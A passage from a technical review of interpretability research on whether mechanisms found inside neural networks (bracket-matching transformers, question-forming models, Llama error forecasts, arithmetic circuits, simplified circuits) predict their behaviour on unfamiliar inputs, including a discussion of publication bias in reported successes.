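Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into yes-or-no questions. The models all had the same design and about 19 million parameters, so they could not be told apart by their settings. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct question is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could produce it by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In every familiar sentence, these were the same word.

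The two rules produce different questions from new sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of familiar sentences, gave more than 20% of their attention to the main auxiliary just before the model began the question. They found such a head in 59 models, and 76% of these models favored the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences. Of all the models that favored this rule, 85% had such a head.

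These rates imply that about 53 of the 79 models favored the main-auxiliary rule. The AUROC was 0.76, so the heads carry some information, but they improve only slightly on a constant guess. Forecasting the main-auxiliary rule for every model would have been right 67% of the time, and forecasting it only for models with the head would have been right about 72% of the time.

### Heads that work against the rule they forecast

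To test whether the bracket models depend on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy on new strings often changed a lot, and whether it rose or fell depended on the type of hierarchical head.

*Violation-detecting heads* always give more attention to violations. After the ablation, models with these heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads help carry it out. *Sign-matching heads* favor violations only when the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise favor positions that are not violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so the attention pattern had been suppressing the rule even though it predicted that models would follow it. Ablating one head at a time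 changed behavior in the same directions, though less strongly.

However, the reversal is clear only when heads are classified by their behavior on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as the forecasts did, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. Heads classified on new strings were also a good sign of the nesting rule, since 94% of the models that had one followed it, but identifying them requires running the model on those strings. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it, but it is weaker evidence that the heads used to make the forecasts did so.

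Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may help on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones. The heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so they are unlikely to be leftovers from early training.

In the question models, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed average performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point and didn't affect performance on familiar sentences. These heads were still somewhat useful for forecasting, even though ablation revealed no role for them. Backup components may take over when a head is ablated, so this result doesn't prove that the heads normally do nothing.

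### A heuristic that appears only on new strings

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed the first-symbol rule on the new strings, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. Their judgments of individual strings were nearly identical. On familiar strings, this rule would be right only about 75% of the time, because it accepts every valid string but also half of the invalid ones. These models were right at least 99% of the time on familiar strings, so they must have used something else there.

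Li and colleagues think the rule comes from a *vestigial circuit*, which forms early in training and which the model later learns to suppress, but only on familiar data. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase during training. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up following the counting rule, perhaps because weight decay removed the old circuit. The researchers inferred the circuit from behavior and training history but did not locate it in the weights.

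A researcher could have studied one of these 18 models on familiar strings, correctly concluded that it counts brackets, and predicted that it would accept all the new strings. That prediction would have been wrong for the roughly 55% that begin with a closing bracket. The researcher could have correctly ruled out the nesting rule from the absence of hierarchical heads, but would have had no evidence from this of the first-symbol rule. The model's single layer and lack of weight decay would have been a better warning, but only to someone who had already seen similar models fail this way.

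### Forecasting which answers are correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a different question. They used one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for their main experiments and tried to forecast which of its answers would be correct on five tasks:

- **Names:** output the name that appears only once, the task that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small.
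- **Prices:** say whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- **Cities:** give the country a city is in.
- **Exam questions:** answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects.
- **Harry Potter:** avoid identifying passages from the books when told to pretend not to know them.

For each task, other researchers had proposed an intermediate quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer. In the names task, this quantity is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the quantity by searching for directions in the model's activations. Replacing the activations along these directions should change the answer just as changing the quantity would. They used the quantity to forecast correctness in two ways.

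*Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the quantity from a new prompt works properly when inserted into familiar ones.

1. Run the model on the new prompt, for example one with Chinese names, and save its activations and its answer.
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one in which Mary and John are working and Mary gives something to someone. The answer is "John", the second name.
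3. Replace only the part of the activations that carries the quantity:
   *r*′ = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*)*r*(familiar) + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *r*(new),
   where *r* is a list of activations, *I* is the identity matrix and the rows of *Q* are the directions found earlier.
4. Check the output. If the model chose the first name in the new prompt, it should now choose "Mary".
5. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The more often the output changes as expected, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt was correct.

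A model that reached its answer by the usual route should have computed a clear value of "first" or "second" that works in any prompt. If the model guessed or took another route, the inserted activations should have a less consistent effect.

*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. It uses a simple classifier, trained on familiar prompts, to distinguish "first" from "second" based on the same part of the activations. On a new prompt, the forecast is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. This probability should be low if the activations lie between the two groups or are unlike any in the training data.

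Both methods need the model's activations on the new input, and counterfactual simulation also needs its answer. They can therefore detect a bad answer, as the arithmetic error probes do, but can't identify risky inputs before the model runs. Li and colleagues, by contrast, made their forecasts without running any model on the new strings.

### Scores on familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output tokens, and with probes trained to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. One probe read activations at the last token of the prompt. Another read activations that lie outside the located quantity and have no causal role in the proposed mechanism.

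On familiar kinds of prompt, causal features had no consistent advantage. The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on Harry Potter, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. On names, simulation scored 0.999 and the last-token probe scored 0.822. The probe with no causal role scored between 0.595 and 0.859 on the five tasks.

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer but did lower the model's accuracy. The table shows the AUROC for one such change per task.

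| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe with no causal role | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: examples only from Suriname | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions: extra option "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
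| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was largest where the model made the most errors. In the cities task, the researchers varied the country used in the examples. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of the answers right, and its confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93 as predictors. With examples from Suriname, the model got 72% right, and the best confidence score fell to 0.74 while simulation stayed at 0.93.

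Besides reading different activations from the ordinary probes, counterfactual simulation uses several runs per prompt and a description of how the task should work, so its higher scores don't by themselves show that causal role matters. Comparing the same kind of probe in different places is fairer. With Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.81 on the located quantity and 0.61 on the last token. It also scored higher on the located quantity for every change to the prices and cities tasks. On exam questions and Harry Potter, where the quantity is at the last token anyway, the two probes scored almost the same.

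Value probing reads the same causal quantity as counterfactual simulation but was much less accurate, so finding the right part of the activations isn't enough to forecast accurately. Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

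All these forecasts predict whether an answer is correct, but not which wrong answer the model will give. As with the arithmetic probes, warnings would be less reliable in practice than on these balanced test sets, because only 8% of the model's answers to the reworded Harry Potter request were wrong.

### Whether causal role matters for forecasting

The two studies seem to disagree, mostly because their designs differ. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role gave better forecasts on changed prompts, while Li and colleagues found that attention heads could forecast a rule without helping to carry it out.

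Li and colleagues compared different models. Training that leads a model to the nesting rule may also produce sign-matching heads, in which case the heads are a useful sign of the rule even if they play no part in applying it. Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model, whose training history was the same for every prompt, so a feature could forecast errors only if it varied with them from one prompt to the next. A feature with no role in producing the answer might do this by coincidence on familiar prompts, but there is little reason to expect the coincidence to persist when the prompts change.

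The studies also differed in what they measured and when. The bracket forecasts relied on the heads following the same rule on new strings that they seemed to follow on familiar ones, but the heads sometimes behaved differently on the new strings. Huang and colleagues measured each feature on the new prompt itself, so their measurements already reflected any such change.

Their results are therefore compatible, and both show that a strong causal effect is different from a good forecast. For a more direct comparison, researchers could take one of the bracket models that sometimes accepts improperly nested strings and test whether violation-detecting heads forecast its individual mistakes better than sign-matching heads do. The violation-detecting heads should forecast better if causal role matters within a model.

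### Forecasts in larger models

Lee and colleagues wrote in 2026 that detecting failures to generalize was still a significant challenge for interpretability. Some studies that year scored forecasts on larger networks, with mixed results.

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same arithmetic problems written in digits, such as 44 + 22, and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

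For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for problems written in digits. They then estimated how much the model relied on these neurons for each problem written in words. This estimate compares the model's activations on the problem and on a version with plus and minus swapped, so it requires running the model on the new input but not knowing the correct answer.

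Models were more accurate in English when their important neurons for English overlapped more with those for digits, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. These results come from only 13 models, and models that were better overall may simply have had both more overlap and higher accuracy.

Forecasts for individual problems avoid this difficulty because they compare problems within one model. A model almost always got a problem wrong when it hardly used its digit neurons, but the result was less certain when it did use them. De Varda and colleagues therefore conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. Predicting failure is less impressive for Italian, because always forecasting failure would be right for about 93% of problems in a typical model.

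The researchers compared their measure, reliance on the digit neurons, with simpler ones on Llama-3.1-8B. For English, it accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness, and the model's uncertainty about its next token accounted for 11.9%. For Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. The neuron measure added some information that uncertainty lacked, and it matched or beat probes trained on 2,000 labeled problems. Replacing the neurons' activations directly gave similar results, so their causal role varies with correctness. But the researchers don't know what the neurons compute, so they can't use a mechanism to work out which problems the model will get wrong.

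For image classifiers, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 networks by how well they should handle unfamiliar styles of image. Their score compares the circuits that a network uses for each category in different styles:

score = average similarity for the same category − average similarity for different categories.

A network scores well if it recognizes dogs in much the same way in every style and keeps its dog circuit distinct from its cat circuit. On a benchmark with four styles, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a held-out style. The best measure based on similar activations reached 0.58.

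Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but they assume that more accurate networks have higher scores. They support this assumption with the same experiments that test the forecasts. The 48 networks combine four architectures with different training methods. Because settings alone worked so well for the bracket models, a ranking by architecture and training method would be an important baseline here.

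*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that could provide a stricter test on mathematical reasoning. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem that a model has solved and must forecast whether the model will still be right on altered versions, such as ones with different numbers. The organizers score the forecasts on 30 unpublished problems, so entrants can't adjust their methods to the answers.

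In a trial with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures varied between test runs by about 8 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The rules let entrants rely entirely on output probabilities or other external signs, so a winning entry need not use any mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final results on December 1, 2026.

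## Which features of the settings made the predictions work

Some of the predictions so far came from a formula that scores every possible answer, while others came from attention patterns that nobody had traced to an output. The table below compares the main cases.

| Case | Possible inputs | How complete the account was | Prediction | Did a rival predict the same? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
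| Modular addition | 12,769 pairs | Formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits | Scores of wrong answers | No | Close fit, but researchers had seen every output |
| Modular addition with one circle kept | 3,481 pairs | Formula explains about 99% of the variance | Which differences fail | No | Correct, in an altered network |
| Copying random tokens | Too many to list | Matching and copying read from small models' weights | Models copy nonsense | Word associations, no; copying by position, yes | Correct in small models; some larger ones failed on long sequences |
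| Othello | Real and impossible boards | Board representation, but only part of the rule for moves | Legal moves after an edit | No | Exact in at least 94% of cases; ordinary mistakes not predicted |
| One-layer addition | 10 billion sums | Every step described, one untested | Errors when a carry crosses two columns of 9 | Partly | High loss, but no separate accuracy for these sums |
| Addition in language models | Three-digit sums | One-column rule, partly traced | Which sums fail, and how often | Not for sums without carries | Right sums in two models, but too many errors predicted |
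| Repeated names | Sentences from templates | Roles for 26 attention heads | More errors if the right name appears twice | No | Errors rose from 0.7% to 23.4% |
| Line breaks and @@ | Ordinary prose | Four steps, traced in one model | A miscount after @@ | Partly | Line break no longer reliable |
| Apple labeled "iPod" | Photographs | Neurons for words and things | Label changes to "iPod" | Yes | Correct |
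| Bracket rules in 270 models | Strings of up to 40 brackets | An attention pattern | Which rule a model follows | Yes, and more accurately | AUROC of 0.85, against 0.95 for training settings |

More complete accounts of a mechanism allowed more exact predictions. The modular-addition formula gives the scores of individual wrong answers. In the cases involving names and line breaks, researchers could predict which change to the input would cause errors, but not how many errors it would cause.

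Few studies have varied one feature of a setting while holding the others fixed, so most evidence on why the predictions worked comes from comparing networks that differ in several ways.

### A finite set of inputs and familiar symbols

A finite set of inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a prediction to succeed. Small language models copied sequences of random tokens as expected, although nobody could list every such sequence. Li and colleagues used bracket strings of at most 40 symbols of two kinds, which allows about 2.2 trillion strings. Some of their models still fell back on a dormant heuristic that had not shown up on familiar strings.

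A small set of inputs helps because researchers can run all of them and find every exception. But they then have no untested inputs left on which to predict the network's behavior.

The role of familiar symbols is harder to judge because nearly all the successful predictions about text involved them. A random sequence is new to a model, but the model has seen each token in it many times. An induction head finds matches by comparing embeddings, and training would barely have shaped the embedding of a token that never appeared, so the head might miss a match it should find under the rule. Comparing how well models copy common and very rare tokens would test this.

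### An exact rule for the task

When a task follows an exact rule, as addition does, researchers can tell which outputs are errors and what the network might be computing. For addition, they could list the steps any correct method requires and look for each one in the network.

Ordinary prose has no rule that determines one right answer, but researchers used templates in which every sentence has one. This let them predict that repeating the right name would cause errors. A small, well-defined task within a vaguer one may therefore be enough for such predictions to work.

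A model may not follow a task's rule even when the rule is exact. Othello has exact rules, but researchers who knew them and the model's board representation still couldn't predict the model's ordinary mistakes. Closing brackets in computer code is an even simpler task that also has an exact rule, and some language models fail at it every time.

### One mechanism in control of the output

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The code `print(str(str(742` needs three closing brackets, which all seven models can write as a single token. The models always succeeded when the code needed one or two brackets, but all four sizes of GPT-2 failed every time it needed four.

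The researchers checked which attention heads and neurons gave the right token a higher logit than the other three bracket tokens. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 34 did this at least 70% of the time for at least one of the four bracket counts, but only one did so for all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model.

Most components are much less selective. One neuron in CodeLlama raises the logit of four brackets when the code needs four, but it also raises the logit of three. The output depends on the sum of many such contributions, so unreliable components can outweigh reliable ones. In a hypothetical example, one reliable head adds 4 to the right token's logit, and five unreliable heads each add 1 to the same wrong token's logit, so the wrong token scores higher, 5 to 4. Multiplying the reliable head's contribution by 1.5 makes the right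 token score higher, 6 to 5.

Rai and colleagues made this kind of change in the real models, multiplying the contributions of the most reliable heads by 1.1 to 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. The method failed for four brackets in GPT-2 Small, and they don't know why. They also used synthetic prompts, which they say may have exaggerated the gains.

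A researcher who had studied only the best attention heads in GPT-2 XL could have predicted that the intact model would succeed on prompts it always got wrong. The task had an exact rule, familiar symbols and only a few plausible answers, but no reliable mechanism controlled the output.

Swaroop's modular-addition networks are a better-controlled comparison because the task and inputs stayed the same. The rotation mechanism was present in the weights whether or not some training labels were wrong, but it controlled the output only in networks trained on correct labels.

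A prediction based on one mechanism can still be correct when several mechanisms control the behavior, as long as they lead to the same output. Language models can copy English words through either token heads or concept heads, so someone who knew about only one type of head would have predicted the right words.

A component's effect on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its effect on new ones. When Li and colleagues forced their bracket models to spread attention evenly, the effects on familiar and new strings correlated at only 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup components compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If ablating a component does no harm on familiar inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the component won't matter on new ones.

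### A small unexplained remainder

A simplified description can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, demonstrated this with two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets. The strings had 20 kinds of bracket and were at most ten levels deep. The models appeared to work in two steps:

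1. The first layer calculates how deeply each position is nested.
2. The second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket, which determines the kind of closing bracket needed.

The researchers simplified the second layer by keeping only the strongest directions in the activations that its attention head compares. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on strings with familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

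The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That isn't enough to distinguish a bracket at depth 4 from candidates at depths 2 and 6. Simple strings may contain few such similar candidates, so coarse information may be enough for them.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that made the head give all its attention to its highest-scoring position instead of spreading some elsewhere. This version matched the original on new structures but did slightly better on strings more than ten levels deep. Someone relying on it would therefore have overestimated the original model, the opposite of the error they would have made by relying on the four directions.

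The problem also appeared in real code. The researchers trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement didn't clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people provides other clues about which bracket comes next.

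In both tasks, the remainder that the mechanism did not explain was small only on familiar data. To support a prediction, researchers would have to measure the remainder on the kind of input the prediction covers, or have another reason to expect it to stay small there. Even if it is small, structureless error can prevent a guarantee.

Measuring the remainder also has problems. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing all activity outside it, which changes the circuit's inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. For most tasks, they then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on held-out prompts, even when the model was wrong.

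Researchers compared pairs of circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed this result in 96 of 100 such cases that the researchers had selected. But they also replaced activity outside the circuit when they measured agreement on held-out prompts, so neither measurement shows how the circuit works when the rest of the model runs normally.

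A good score doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using prompts that were half sums and half questions about which object was in a given box. On a scale where 1 matches the whole model, the combined circuit scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums, so the combined circuit had probably merged two mechanisms.

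Some predictions work even when the known mechanism leaves a sizable part of the network's behavior unexplained. For example, researchers correctly predicted that repeating the right name would cause errors, although running the recorded circuit alone on those prompts would have led them to expect almost none.

### Internal states that familiar inputs produce

When both names appeared twice, the isolated name-completion circuit still chose "Mary", although the algorithm it was described as using should have failed. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to what they call *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, John.

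Isolating the circuit cut the paths that would have detected the second "Mary". One of the heads that suppress names then attended more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary", instead of about equally. The circuit therefore succeeded because of how researchers tested it, and its success doesn't show that the model can solve such prompts this way.

This case lacked one feature because the new prompts put the model in an unfamiliar internal state. All the prompts used to find the circuit contained exactly one duplicated name, so they could not show what happens when two duplicated names compete. S2 hacking can't occur on those prompts either, so it could be missed even though the circuit left little of the model's behavior on them unexplained. The attention heads kept their roles, so the prediction that the model would do worse still held.

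A prediction can hold on an unfamiliar input if each part of the model's internal state is familiar from training. Othello-GPT's moves almost always matched the edited boards, even those that no legal game could reach, and every square on those boards was "mine", "yours" or "empty". By contrast, training never produced a depth of 11 in the nested-bracket models, and the original model's accuracy fell to about 75% on more deeply nested strings.

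A description can be inaccurate even when the values are familiar. The four-direction simplification, for example, also failed on new structures within the usual ten levels. Researchers can also predict behavior in unfamiliar states if they know what the network does there. For example, image classifiers drift toward a constant output, although researchers saw this before they explained it.

### Training that removes leftover mechanisms

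The evidence is best controlled for weight decay, because Li and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and architecture fixed. The dormant heuristic took over only in one-layer models trained without weight decay. For one-layer models trained with it, someone who had correctly identified the counting rule on familiar strings would have correctly predicted the behavior on unfamiliar ones.

In modular addition, weight decay removed memorized answers that interfered with rotation. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar sequence in a network that combines elements of a group. The network memorized its training data in the first 2,000 epochs, then developed a general mechanism until about epoch 87,000. Its error on held-out inputs dropped suddenly during a cleanup phase that lasted until epoch 120,000. The total size of the weights fell while the mechanism formed and then dropped sharply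 during cleanup, as expected if weight decay drove the change.

Weight decay doesn't determine which mechanism remains. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it made models with one or three layers more likely to count brackets, but two-layer models more likely to check nesting. Other kinds of training pressure may also work. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization in their own networks, but they cite another study's argument that an instability in training can have a similar effect.

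The evidence is much weaker for large language models. The studies of repeated names and line breaks each examined a single trained model, so they can't show whether a different training method would have made the behavior easier or harder to predict.

### Which features look necessary

Predicting a particular output from a mechanism seems to require two features. First, the mechanism, or several mechanisms that agree, must control the output on the new input, which was not the case in bracket completion. Second, the description of the mechanism must cover the internal states that the input produces, which it did not when both names appeared twice.

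A description that meets these requirements is almost by definition right about the new input. The requirements are still useful because researchers can check parts of them before looking at the model's output. For example, they could run the model on a new prompt and see whether one name or two activate the duplicate-token heads. If two do, they should predict a drop in accuracy, but not its size. This check requires running part of the model, so it gives up some of the advantage of predicting from the input alone.

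Vaguer predictions require less knowledge of the mechanism. Li and colleagues could predict which rule a model would follow without knowing whether the attention heads they used to make the prediction helped carry out that rule.

A mechanism is easier to find and check when the task follows an exact rule and has few enough inputs that researchers can run every one, but predictions have succeeded without either condition. Weight decay probably helps by removing competing mechanisms, though it matters less if researchers can show that no competing mechanism is active on the new inputs.

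Other features are hard to separate. If one mechanism controls the output on new inputs, the unexplained remainder on those inputs is usually small too, so the two features may be different measures of the same thing. Familiar symbols usually produce familiar internal states, and few cases have one without the other. Modular addition has all six features, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered.

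A more informative experiment would train small networks on one task and vary each feature separately. Researchers could add wrong labels to weaken the mechanism's control, vary weight decay, and choose test inputs whose internal values lie inside or outside the usual range. They would then make predictions for every combination, including those where they expect the predictions to fail.

### Selection among published cases

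The cases in the table are a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to publish a mechanism that predicted something correctly than one that didn't, and they often choose tasks that look tractable. Few registered their predictions publicly before testing them, so readers usually can't tell how many other predictions those researchers had tested.

Selective publication can make the success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 100 research groups each make a prediction from a mechanism and 30 are right. If 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures are published, readers will see 27 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 79%. Publishing every result would correct this to 30%, but that rate would still apply only to the tasks the groups chose to study.

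Rai, Geva and Yao come closer to a fair count because they tested many combinations and reported the failures. They created 32 variants of four well-known tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested whether it still explained the model's behavior on related variants. The table shows how often circuits carried over from one variant to another.

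| Task | Pairs tested | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Choosing between names | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits carried over both ways in 32% of pairs. About three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task, and giving each task equal weight raises the figure to about 51%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a case. Even a small change to a task can make a circuit fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

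This count of circuits measures whether the same components remain sufficient, not whether a person who understands them can predict what the model will do. All four tasks were also already popular among interpretability researchers, so the sample still favors tractable tasks.

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim needs clear criteria for success and failure. A fair count of predictions could apply this in five steps:

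1. Choose tasks and models at random from a list fixed in advance, and include those for which nobody finds a mechanism.
2. Have researchers describe each mechanism using only familiar inputs.
3. Give the descriptions to people who haven't seen the model's outputs on the new inputs. They predict specific outputs, including wrong answers, or say that the description doesn't settle the matter.
4. Have others make predictions from simpler information, such as test scores, training settings or which inputs look hard.
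5. Publish every result, and compare the two groups on inputs where their predictions differ.

The number of predictions would also need to be fairly large. If 15 of 20 predictions were right, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. If 75 of 100 were right, the range would narrow to about 65% to 83%, provided that the predictions covered many tasks and models instead of 100 inputs to the same network.
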